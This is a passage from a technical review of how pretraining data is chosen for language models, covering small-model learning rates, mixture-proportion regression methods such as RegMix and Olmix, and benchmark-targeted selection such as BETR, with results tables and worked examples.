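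With a typical learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With rates below $10^{-4}$, it was above 0.92 for all three families of small model. The highest correlation, above 0.95, came from using GPT-2 Small to predict Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. The learning rate for this result is $10^{-5}$ in Wang and colleagues' introduction but $10^{-6}$ in the caption of the corresponding plot. Both rates are within the range they recommend.

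These correlations are for rankings by validation loss on the Pile, not by few-shot score. Wang and colleagues say that a low learning rate ranks corpora mainly by how similar they are to the validation text, and ten of the 23 recipes came from the Pile itself. The blends of web text were made using a rating that favours pages resembling Wikipedia, which is only a small part of the Pile. When each blend was trained at its best learning rate, the one with the largest share of low-rated pages, 50%, reached the lowest loss. The order of the blends might have been different on another validation text.

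Training the small models at low learning rates also helped with few-shot scores, though the evidence there is thinner. On HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC Easy and two other question sets, it generally brought the small models' rankings of data recipes closer to those from large models. A developer who took the small models' top few recipes and tuned a large model on each would also have come closer to the best available average accuracy. None of the five tests requires much multi-step working, so the results don't show whether low learning rates help with the difficulty DataDecide found with mathematics.

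Wang and colleagues' criticism also applies to DataDecide, because Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula that depends on model size and not on the recipe. Some recipes may have lost at a billion parameters only because the rate didn't suit them. If so, the ranking that the small models had to predict was partly an artefact of the settings. There is also no agreed standard rate. DataDecide's 150-million-parameter models used $4.2\times10^{-3}$, 14 times what Wang and colleagues treat as standard for a model of about that size. Neither study has a target model much larger than a billion parameters, and repeating Wang and colleagues' search over settings for every recipe at 7 or 32 billion would take more compute than the training run it was meant to guide.

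## Experiments that change only the proportions of the mixture

In another group of experiments, researchers keep the documents the same and change only the share of training that each source receives, whereas the corpora compared so far contained different documents. The shares must add up to 100%, so raising the share of code, for example, lowers the share of at least one other source. A change in score therefore reflects both the increase and the decrease.

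Proportional sampling, a common default, gives each source a share of the mixture that matches its size. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note that this keeps any single source from repeating too often. They still regard it as a strong baseline because it adds almost no overhead and behaves predictably.

### How far scores move

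In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models, each with a billion parameters, on different mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. The sources include web pages, Wikipedia, research papers, court documents, code and company emails. Each model trained on 25 billion tokens, and its score on each test is the mean of six results, one for each number of solved examples in the prompt, from zero to five. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for six of the 13 tests.

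| Test | Chance | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 33% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 2.9 |
| ARC Easy | about 25% | 44.9% | 52.2% | 7.3 |
| PIQA | 50% | 60.2% | 69.0% | 8.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 33.0% | 43.4% | 10.4 |
| LAMBADA | about 0% | 18.9% | 33.5% | 14.6 |
| Average of all 13 | | 43.7% | 47.9% | 4.2 |

The models scored at or near chance on SocialIQA and WinoGrande whatever they had trained on, so the narrow gaps on these tests don't mean that data are unimportant for those skills. Scores this close to chance also make the two tests hard to use for choosing data at this size.

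The wide gaps overstate what a developer could gain by adjusting a sensible mixture. Liu and colleagues deliberately sampled extreme mixtures, including ones that leave a source out or consist almost entirely of one source. The best and worst models also vary from test to test, so no single mixture produces all the gains, and the gap in the average score is much smaller than the gap on LAMBADA. The best and worst of 64 models would also differ somewhat by chance alone.

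In a second comparison, closer to a real decision, Liu and colleagues trained one model on the proportions chosen by the Pile's creators, one on the Pile's web pages alone, and one on a mixture chosen by their own method, RegMix. The average scores over 14 tests were 45.1%, 46.8% and 47.3%. RegMix gained 2.2 points over the creators' mixture, but using only web pages gained 1.7 points without any search. HellaSwag accounted for much of the improvement, rising from 37.4% to 44.2%. WinoGrande stayed at 53.1%, and MultiRC, a reading test, fell from 54.3% to 51.7%. The creators' mixture is rich in research papers, legal documents and patents, so it probably left more room for improvement on everyday tests than a modern web-based mixture would.

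RegMix found a better mixture than random search. On the 13 tests that Liu and colleagues gave the 64 models, training on RegMix's mixture gave an average score of 49.0%, compared with 47.9% for the best of the 64.

### Web text, Wikipedia and the scores

Liu and colleagues compared the 64 models' losses on each source with their test scores. Loss on the Pile's web pages tracked most of the tests better than loss on Wikipedia, which they had expected to be a good guide because Wikipedia has a reputation for quality and several tests draw on it. For HellaSwag, the correlation with web-page loss was close to 1. They suggest that web pages do well because they cover so many topics. The choice of tests must matter too, since none of them requires code or multi-step arithmetic, and the result does not show which loss would track tests that do.

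Two years later, Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed the small models from the same project. They used an equation that statisticians developed for recipes whose ingredients must add up to a fixed total:

$$\hat{L}(x)=\sum_i \beta_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the predicted loss on web text and $x_i$ is the share of source $i$. With only the first sum, an even mixture of two sources would have a predicted loss midway between their separate losses. The second sum allows for pairs that do better or worse than that. For web pages and arXiv research papers, $\beta_{ij}$ is −2.62, so an even mixture of the two has a predicted loss 0.66 below the midpoint (2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5). The four strongest interactions in the fitted equation all pair web pages with a specialist source and lower the loss. Mao and Du conclude that web text is valuable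 mainly in combination with other text.

At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation: a moderate amount of web text is enough to achieve most of the reduction in loss on web text. Suppose that a model trained only on research papers has a loss of 6.0 on web text, one trained only on web pages has 3.0, and one trained on half of each has 3.3. The midpoint is 4.5, so the equation would give a strong beneficial interaction of −4.8, even though the blend is worse than web pages alone. The good scores of the web-only model are consistent with this explanation. The coefficients for single sources also need careful interpretation. The most favourable one is for the Enron emails, which total under 2 gigabytes and so could make up only a tiny fraction of a large training run.

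### Predicting the best mixture from small models

There are too many possible mixtures to try them all, even with small models. RegMix and most later methods therefore treat the problem as regression:

1. Draw a few dozen to a few hundred mixtures at random and train a small proxy model on each.
2. Measure the loss or test results of every proxy model.
3. Fit an equation that predicts those results from the shares.
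4. Search for the mixture with the best predicted result, and train the target model on it.

Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models on a billion tokens each, which took about 2% of the computation needed to train a single model with a billion parameters. They fitted the results with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, then averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted results. They found that training more proxy models for a shorter time improved the predictions. For example, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

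Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the choices behind each step while developing the mixture for Olmo 3. They divided the DCLM web corpus into 24 topics and measured models on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. All results were in bits per byte of the correct answer, so lower is better. With 128 proxy runs, the equation that led to the best mixture was a log-linear one, fitted separately for each task:

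$$\hat{f}_i(p)=c_i+\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}A_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

In this equation, $\hat{f}_i(p)$ is the predicted bits per byte on task $i$, $p_j$ is the share of source $j$, and $c_i$ is a floor that no mixture can get below. A more negative $A_{ij}$ means source $j$ helps more with task $i$. Moving a percentage point from one source to another always changes the distance to the floor by the same proportion, so each further point brings a smaller absolute gain.

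An invented example with two sources and two tasks shows how the equation leads to a mixture. For question answering, let the floor be 0.5, with $A=-1$ for web pages and $A=0$ for code. For programming, let the floor be 0.2, with $A=-0.8$ for web pages and $A=-2.8$ for code. The predictions are:

| Share of code | Question answering | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.868 | 0.649 | 0.759 |
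| 10% | 0.907 | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| 20% | 0.949 | 0.501 | 0.725 |
| 30% | 0.997 | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 1.107 | 0.365 | 0.736 |

Each addition of code makes question answering worse and programming better. The average is lowest at about 30% code, where adding another percentage point would worsen question answering as much as it improved programming.

The best share of code depends on how many tasks of each kind are in the average. With three such programming tasks for every question-answering task, it would be 66% in this example. This can happen in practice, because Chen, Murray and colleagues count each programming language and each part of MMLU as a separate task. An optimised mixture is therefore best for a particular test suite, and a developer who adds tests for one skill is in effect choosing to train on more text that helps with that skill.

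They also found that the number of proxy runs needed grows linearly with the number of sources. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, or 75 runs for 24 topics. Differences in the number of runs may explain why earlier researchers each reported that a different equation worked best. LightGBM, for example, still fitted poorly with 118 runs, whereas RegMix fitted it with 512.

Chen, Murray and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the exact mixture that their equation predicted would be best. It did worse than one trained on a mixture that they had kept closer to the natural proportions with a penalty. An equation fitted to small models contains errors, and a search for the lowest prediction will tend to find mixtures for which the prediction is too low.

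### Limits on repeating data

The equation may call for more text than exists. If code makes up 5% of the available tokens and a mixture sets its share at 40%, a training run as long as the whole corpus would go through the code eight times. Proxy models don't reveal the problem, because their runs are so short that even a small source lasts. Chen, Murray and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which up to four passes through the same text did negligible harm but more repetition had diminishing value. They therefore add a limit to the search:

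$$p_j \le \frac{k\,N_j}{R}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of tokens available from source $j$, $R$ is the length of the final run in tokens, and $k$ is the largest number of passes allowed. If the invented example had 50 billion tokens of code and a run of 1,000 billion tokens, a limit of four passes would cap code at 20% of the mixture. The average would then be 0.725 instead of 0.722, which is only slightly worse.

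The limit changed the real mixtures considerably. As Chen, Murray and colleagues raised $k$ from two passes to no limit, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share about literature fell. Literature had received a large share under the tight limit mainly because better sources had run out. The best proportions for a short run may therefore be unusable in a long one. Applying the limit only in the final search gave 0.765 bits per byte, while applying it to the proxy mixtures as well gave 0.786, probably because the proxy models then covered too narrow a range of mixtures.

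### How small the proxy models can be

Two published figures seem to conflict on how well models with a million parameters rank mixtures for larger ones. Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 97% with billion-parameter models, where 100% means an identical order. Chen, Murray and colleagues found about 73% and consider models of that size unreliable. In their tests, the correlation reached about 89% with models of 15 million parameters or more, and they chose models with 30 million.

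The figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues compared the order their regression predicted for 64 large models with the actual order, ranked by loss on web text. Their prediction uses all 512 small models, which averages out much of the luck in individual runs. Chen, Murray and colleagues instead paired each small model with a large one trained on the same mixture and compared their average results on the 52 tasks. Those tasks include mathematics and code, which a tiny model has little capacity to learn. The mixtures also differed, since topics within one web corpus are more alike than emails and patents are.

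Chen, Murray and colleagues inspected RegMix's public code and found that its smallest model, labelled "one million parameters", has closer to 15 million, a size that worked well in their own tests. They also noticed that RegMix used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting the regression and to report how well it fitted, which can make the fit look better than it is. This probably had little effect on the headline figure. When Mao and Du refitted LightGBM to the public results, they obtained 96% for the billion-parameter models, with a 95% interval from 91% to 98%.

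The reliability of shorter training runs also varies by skill. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, trained 96 models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens each, then checked how well shorter runs reproduced their ranking. Runs of 2 billion tokens had a rank correlation with the full runs of 0.85 for mathematics and 0.60 for code, but only 0.12 for a group of everyday tests that included HellaSwag and PIQA. With 12 billion tokens, the correlations rose to 0.97, 0.94 and 0.54. The shorter runs were much less accurate at ranking the best quarter of the mixtures, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

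DataDecide found almost the reverse, with small models predicting ARC and MMLU well and mathematics hardly at all. The target models probably explain the difference. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on mixtures that included dedicated mathematics and code. These models could solve a fair number of GSM8K problems, so their mathematics scores showed real differences between mixtures for the small models to predict. Their scores on the everyday tests varied little between mixtures, and those differences were mostly noise.

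To avoid training a proxy model for every mixture, the same team trained seven models, one per dataset, and averaged their weights in the proportions of the mixture they wanted to test. This works only if the models share a starting point and further training moves their weights only a little from it. With about 210 billion training tokens in total, the merged models ranked mixtures with an average correlation of 0.81, while separately trained proxy models needed 1,344 billion tokens to do as well.

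### The gain over natural proportions

To measure the benefit, Chen, Murray and colleagues imitated the development of a real corpus. They started with the 24 web topics and added, revised, removed and subdivided sources in five steps, ending with 64 sources that included 15 programming languages, mathematical web pages and scientific PDFs. After each step they kept the old proportions among the unaffected sources and recomputed only the rest. A billion-parameter model trained on the final mixture for 100 billion tokens achieved 11.6% better average bits per byte than one trained on natural proportions. Recomputing all the proportions at each step raised the improvement to 12.2% but took 832 proxy runs instead of 216. The best mixture of this kind matched the final result of training on natural proportions in about a third of the training steps.

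An 11.6% improvement in bits per byte is a fall from, say, 0.80 to 0.71. It is not an 11.6-point gain in accuracy, and it doesn't show how many more questions the model would answer correctly. The mixture was also optimised for the same tasks that measured the improvement. Natural proportions are a weak baseline here because the task suite includes a lot of code and mathematics, while most of the available text is neither.

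### Code and mathematics

A cleaner test of code's effect would increase its share of the mixture, shrink the other sources in proportion, and track scores on arithmetic and everyday tests. The best recent evidence comes from comparisons of whole mixtures in which several shares changed at once. These comparisons show which scores trade off against each other, but they can't isolate code's effect on arithmetic scores.

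Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an industrial example. Poolside develops models for programming, and it had designed the mixture for its larger model, Laguna M.1, by hand. For the smaller Laguna XS.2, it built a regression system called AutoMixer. Each round used about 60 proxy models of half a billion parameters, trained on some 60 billion tokens each, to explore mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. These proxy models are far larger than those in Olmix. Poolside then trained a three-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of the optimised mixture and compared it with the hand-designed one:

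| Test | Relative change in score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (a stricter HumanEval) | +43% |
| GSM8K | +41% |
| MATH | +25% |
| MMLU | +5% |
| PIQA | −0.9% |
| HellaSwag | −1.3% |
| WinoGrande | −1.4% |
| ARC Challenge | −6.8% |

These percentages are relative to the earlier score. A 41% rise on GSM8K would take a model from 20% to about 28%, and a 6.8% fall on ARC Challenge would take one from 50% to about 47%, so the loss on ARC Challenge could be a sizeable fraction of the gain on GSM8K in percentage points. Scores also rose by 16% to 39% on three held-out benchmarks, including two sets of programming problems, so the mixture did more than fit the tests used to choose it. But the held-out benchmarks are similar to the targets, so they don't show that the model improved at unrelated tasks. The four everyday and science tests suggest that it got slightly worse at some of those.

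Poolside's final mixture for XS.2 contained 30.6% raw code, 25.4% synthetic text and text about code, 25.2% web pages and 9.0% mathematics. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture had 76.1% web pages and 6.9% code. Both mixtures came from searches that used proxy models, and much of the difference reflects what the developers wanted their models to do. AutoMixer's search also penalised large departures from the hand-designed mixture, so that mixture influenced the result.

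Poolside introduced the new system partly to reduce repetition. When training M.1, it had filtered strictly and given high shares to its best sources, and it found that it was repeating them too much over a run of more than 30 trillion tokens. For XS.2, it kept more medium-quality web pages and used language models to rephrase good documents, so that the same material could appear in different words.

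The comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues shows a similar trade-off. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on equal shares of the candidate datasets and another on a mixture chosen by judgement. The second model solved more GSM8K problems (18.2%, compared with 12.5%) and had a higher average on two programming tests (24.6%, compared with 18.3%), but its average on five everyday and science tests was slightly lower (58.1%, compared with 59.0%). A developer who used only those five tests would have chosen equal shares and ended up with a model that solved almost a third fewer GSM8K problems.

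The mixture also matters in midtraining, where Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, compared five mixtures of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge-rich text. One was the best of many recipes tried directly on the target model, and four came from different optimisation methods. All five were serious candidates, so the gaps between their scores are a better guide to how much realistic choices matter than the ranges in RegMix.

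| Test | Lowest of five | Highest of five | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.6% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.9% | 55.3% | 2.4 |
| BBH | 42.9% | 45.5% | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | 65.2% | 70.5% | 5.3 |
| MATH | 32.5% | 39.9% | 7.4 |
| HumanEval | 35.3% | 45.1% | 9.8 |

The choice of mixture changed mathematics and code scores several times as much as it changed MMLU scores. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gap of almost ten points is a difference of 16 problems. Of these results, the BBH scores are the closest to evidence that a mixture can improve reasoning more broadly. BBH's puzzles are neither competition mathematics nor programming, and the three mixtures with the highest MATH scores also had the highest BBH scores. But five mixtures are too few to settle the matter, and those three may have differed from the others in more than their mathematics data.

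### How the best mixture changes with model size

Even when small and large models rank mixtures in much the same order, the best mixture can shift gradually with size. Li, Gu and Zhang therefore fitted an equation that includes the model's size:

$$L(r,M)=C+\sum_{i}\frac{K_i}{\langle t_i,r\rangle^{\alpha_i}\,M^{\beta_i}}$$

Here $r$ is the mixture, $M$ is the model's size and $\langle t_i,r\rangle$ is the amount of an underlying kind of text $i$ in the mixture. The other letters are fitted constants. Each kind of text contributes a loss that falls, at its own rate, as its share of the mixture grows and as the model grows. The idea behind the equation is that a model has limited capacity, and training divides that capacity among the kinds of text in the way that most reduces the loss.

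They had noticed that losses on different kinds of text fall at different rates. In one experiment with three model sizes, the largest model's improvement over the smallest was 2.4 times the middle model's improvement for mathematics, but 4.3 times for knowledge. The middle model had therefore made a larger share of the total improvement in mathematics than in knowledge.

In a simplified case with two sources and $\alpha=1$, suppose the mathematics and knowledge terms are equally large in a small model. The best mixture is then half of each. If the mathematics term falls to 0.25 of its former size in a larger model, and the knowledge term only to 0.64, the best ratio of mathematics to knowledge becomes $\sqrt{0.25/0.64}$, or 0.625, and the best share of mathematics falls to 38%. The knowledge term is now the larger source of loss, so more of the data should go towards reducing it.

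The fitted equation also predicts that, for real models, the best share of knowledge-rich text rises with size and the best shares of mathematics and code fall. Li, Gu and Zhang fitted it on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The models used for fitting had between 12 million and 150 million active parameters per token, while the target model used 1.2 billion of its 55 billion. They did not search for the best mixture at the target size, so the trend is an extrapolation supported by how well the predicted mixture performed.

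That mixture had a weighted average of 53.2% on seven tests, compared with 51.4% for a mixture optimised on small models without accounting for model size and 49.6% for the best hand-designed recipe. Ignoring model size therefore lowered the average by 1.8 points, as much as the small-model search had gained over the hand-designed recipe. An earlier equation that also includes model size reached 52.6%, and its difference from the new mixture could be due to chance. The new mixture also had the highest average on seven other tests not used in the optimisation. The trend comes from midtraining on selected data and may not hold in a full pretraining run, where good mathematics and code data can run out before their shares reach the predicted optimum.

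## Experiments that choose training text to resemble the tests

In the earlier experiments, developers fitted their filters to the benchmarks only indirectly, by keeping whichever filter gave the best scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues at Apple, 2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that directly selects web pages resembling the benchmark questions. The researchers trained more than 500 models to measure how much this raises scores on the targeted benchmarks and how it affects scores on others.

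### How benchmark-targeted ranking works

Most benchmarks come with training questions, separate from the test questions that determine the score. BETR uses the training questions to select web pages in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each training question, together with its answer, into a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same for a random sample of 10 million web pages.
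2. For each question, the software ranks the sampled pages by how similar their numbers are to the question's.
3. Each page's score is the best rank it achieves for any question. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the pages in the top 10% by this score.
4. The classifier rates every page in the full pool, and the developers keep the highest-rated pages, up to 10% of the tokens.

If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of page $j$ for question $i$, the page's score is

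$$s_j=\min_i r_{ij}$$

and a lower score is better. In an invented example with three questions, page A ranks 50th, 900,000th and 4,000,000th, while page B ranks 20,000th for all three. Page A gets the better score because it matches one question very closely. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried rewarding pages that rank fairly high for all questions, which would favour page B. A model trained on that selection averaged 58.2% on ten standard tests, compared with 62.2% for the best-rank method.

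With more than 14,000 questions, a page reaches the top 10% only if it is among the roughly 200 pages, out of 10 million, that are closest to at least one question. Even these pages have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest question, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, so they are far from copies.

BETR trains a classifier to tell web pages that are close to benchmark questions from those that are less close. This classifier was right 75.6% of the time, and training on the text it selected gave an average score of 62.3%. A simpler classifier, trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages, was right 99.5% of the time, but the text it selected gave an average of only 59.7%. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that BETR's classifier learns more useful features because its task is harder.

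### Choosing text for one test at a time

Mizrahi and colleagues chose training text to resemble each of the ten tests separately, then all ten together. They selected it from DCLM-RefinedWeb, the lightly filtered web text that the DCLM team had filtered further to make DCLM-Baseline. Every model had seven billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, so the models differed only in how their training text was selected. The table gives scores in per cent for five of the tests.

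| Text chosen to resemble | ARC Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 72.3 | 56.1 | 78.2 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| ARC Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 81.0 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| PIQA | 75.3 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
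| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten tests | 79.7 | 59.9 | 81.3 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Training on the HellaSwag corpus gives scores of 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, while training on the MMLU corpus gives 50.8% and 53.0%. Which corpus is better depends on the test suite. The HellaSwag corpus leads by about nine points on the average of HellaSwag and PIQA, but the MMLU corpus leads by almost 13 on the average of ARC Easy, MMLU and TriviaQA. Both are plausible suites for comparing corpora, so two developers could prefer different corpora without either making a mistake in the experiment. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the differences, since the standard deviation across ten repeated runs on one corpus was 0.18 points on HellaSwag and 1.1 on MMLU.

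The gap on MMLU probably overstates the difference in knowledge, because the test was multiple-choice and models at this training budget are only beginning to score above chance on it. With ten times as much training, the gap between a model trained on unfiltered text and one trained on DCLM-Baseline shrank from about 25 points to 8.5 (54.6% compared with 63.1%).

Choosing training text to resemble one test often lowers scores on other tests below those from unfiltered text. The corpus chosen to resemble HellaSwag more than halved the TriviaQA score, and five of the ten single-test corpora gave a lower average than unfiltered text. Targeting all ten tests together avoided most of these losses and gave the highest average, though its TriviaQA score was eight points below that of the corpus targeting TriviaQA alone.

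*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and two American universities, reports an independent evaluation of BETR using 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. When the researchers trained a separate model for each of six tests, the average score on the targeted test was 48.8%, compared with 44.9% for randomly chosen text. When they selected a sixth of the tokens for each test and merged the six selections, the average fell to 44.4%, slightly below random. This procedure is cruder than the joint ranking that Mizrahi and colleagues used, and it can include the same page several times. A merged selection still beat random text, at 48.5%, when the researchers measured similarity by which of a language model's internal units respond most strongly to a text.

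### Checks for leaked questions

A method that searches for text resembling a benchmark might find copies of its test questions. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested this, the average score was 62.3% with their original method, 62.4% when they used the test questions instead of the training questions as the target, and 62.5% when they skipped decontamination. The average has a standard deviation of 0.24 points between repeated runs, so neither change had a detectable effect.

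Their decontamination removed passages that shared sequences of 8 to 13 words with the ten tests, so it could miss reworded questions. For this reason, they did not decontaminate their second pool, Nemotron-CC, a web corpus in which language models had rephrased almost a third of the text. Leaked questions are still unlikely to explain gains of this size on DCLM-RefinedWeb. But the training and test questions share subjects and style, so these checks can't distinguish better knowledge from greater familiarity with that kind of question.

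### Scores on tests that were not the target

To test whether the gains extend to other benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues assembled 39 more, including GSM8K, reading tests and law-school entrance questions. They trained seven-billion-parameter models for longer, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested them on both sets. The scores are averages in per cent.

| Selection | DCLM-RefinedWeb: ten tests | DCLM-RefinedWeb: 39 tests | Nemotron-CC: ten tests | Nemotron-CC: 39 tests |
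|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On both pools, the corpus selected to resemble the ten tests scored highest on those tests but about two points below DCLM-Baseline on the other 39. A developer who relied on those ten tests would have chosen the corpus that was weaker on a much wider range of tasks.

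The 46.4% for the corpus that targeted the 39 tests is not a fair measure of general ability, because the developers chose its text to resemble those tests, using all the available questions, including the ones in the final evaluation. The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is not neutral either, because the 39 tests come from the DCLM team's own evaluation suites and some belong to CORE, the average that guided the design of DCLM-Baseline. Unfiltered text gives the fairest comparison. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting the ten tests raised scores by 3.2 points on those tests but did not raise them on the 39.

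Targeting the ten tests produced no overall gain, but it gave slightly higher scores than no filter in common sense, reading, language and world knowledge. The average fell from 22.5% to 20.8% in symbolic problem solving, which covers 15 of the 39 tests, including GSM8K and other arithmetic tests. None of the ten targeted tests consists mainly of multi-step problems, so the selection was unlikely to favour text that teaches how to solve them.

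Mizrahi and colleagues see the reversal as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The results on DCLM-RefinedWeb fit this well. On Nemotron-CC, however, targeting the ten tests raised the average on the other 39 by 3.5 points over no filter, compared with 2.6 points on the targets themselves. Scores on the ten tests there correctly put the selected text above unfiltered text, but wrongly put it above DCLM-Baseline's selection.

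### How the gain varies by test

To compare corpora across scales, the team trained 53 models on each, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and fitted scaling curves. From these they calculated compute multipliers. A multiplier of 4 means that unfiltered text needs four times as much computation to reach the same score, while a multiplier below 1 means that the filter is worse than no filter. On Nemotron-CC, the multipliers were:

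| Test | DCLM-Baseline filter | BETR, targeting the 39 | BETR, targeting the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of all ten | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Targeting the ten tests had an average multiplier of 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC when compared with the DCLM-Baseline filter rather than with no filter.

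Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the information a test requires, such as school science, is concentrated in particular documents, and less when models learn the skill from text in general. The results for ARC Easy and WinoGrande fit this explanation, but TriviaQA, which tests facts, has a multiplier of only 3.6.

Part of the spread comes from the way a multiplier converts points into computation. If a score rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in computation, a gain of $g$ points is equivalent to multiplying computation by

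$$10^{\,g/s}$$

A gain of 4 points therefore gives a multiplier of 10 on a test where $s$ is 4, but about 2.2 where $s$ is 12. In the 140-billion-token runs on Nemotron-CC, for example, targeting the ten tests raised PIQA by 3.4 points and HellaSwag by 3.6, but their multipliers are 9.5 and 2.7. A large multiplier can mean that the data helped a lot or that the test responds slowly to scale.

The multipliers also depend on an unlimited supply of suitable text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, while developers train many finished models on 15 trillion or more.

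### Whether ordinary data design is indirect targeting

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that developers who choose filters by benchmark score are already targeting the benchmarks, though more slowly than BETR does. If they are right, BETR shows the eventual result of choosing filters this way.

A second team at Apple found evidence for part of this argument. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained quality classifiers with several sets of good examples and found that no set was best on every test. Using questions from ARC Easy as the good examples gave the highest ARC Easy score. They also explain why a classifier can favour benchmark-like text even when its examples come from elsewhere. An ideal classifier ranks a document $x$ by the ratio

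$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the numerator is the document's probability among the good examples and the denominator is its probability among ordinary web pages. A high ratio requires a document to be unlike ordinary web text as well as like the examples. In their experiments, the good examples that were least like ordinary web text were also the closest to ARC Easy. As the filter became stricter, models often improved on ARC Easy but became worse at predicting the full set of good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of such filters is in removing bad pages, which would help on many tests and not only on those that guided the design.

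The compute multipliers suggest that choosing among a few filters by their average score gives developers much less control over individual tests than ranking every page by its similarity to the test questions. HellaSwag was one of the tests that guided DCLM-Baseline, yet the DCLM-Baseline filter has a multiplier of only 1.1 on HellaSwag, compared with 2.7 for BETR's ranking.

A more optimistic reply is that targeting can produce general ability if the targets are diverse enough. Training on the corpus that targeted the 39 tests, but not the ten standard ones, gave 65.0% on the ten, compared with 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline. On Nemotron-CC, it led by 66.6% to 65.9%. When the team added target benchmarks in random order, the average on the ten tests stayed flat up to five benchmarks, then rose steadily up to 39.

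Diversity may not be the whole explanation. In the shorter runs, targeting the 39 benchmarks gave 60.9% on the ten tests, compared with 56.0% for unfiltered text. Targeting a single collection of computer-generated mathematics questions gave 60.4%, and targeting the examples behind DCLM-Baseline gave 60.2%. In the longer runs on DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting the 39 benchmarks gave lower scores than unfiltered text on both HellaSwag and PIQA.

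*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used a different selection method and 3.33-billion-parameter models to test whether text chosen for one set of tests also raises scores on another. Text chosen to match BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA raised the average on those three tests by 1.2 to 1.9 points over random text. Text chosen for a separate suite of seven tests raised that average by about as much, but text chosen for the three tests brought no gain on the seven.

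Held-out benchmarks can reveal some of these problems, but only for abilities they cover. Ettinger and colleagues matched each of the four held-out benchmarks in Olmo 3's suite to a broad ability they were already trying to improve, so these benchmarks can't show that a corpus leaves a model weak in an ability the suite doesn't test.

### A smaller comparison of two targets

Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tested in *QuaDMix* what happens when only the target of an automatic search changes. Their method adapts RegMix to choose quality filters and topic proportions together. It sorts documents into 26 topics and combines three existing quality scores, with separate weights and thresholds for each topic. They used 3,000 proxy models with a million parameters each to find the settings with the lowest predicted loss on a target text.

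One search targeted OpenHermes, which the DCLM team had used to train its classifier. The other targeted the training questions of HellaSwag, MMLU, TriviaQA and both halves of ARC. The team then trained a 530-million-parameter model on each selection:

| Test | Targeting OpenHermes | Targeting the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| ARC Easy | 71.1% | 71.3% |
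| MMLU | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| TriviaQA | 21.6% | 22.8% |
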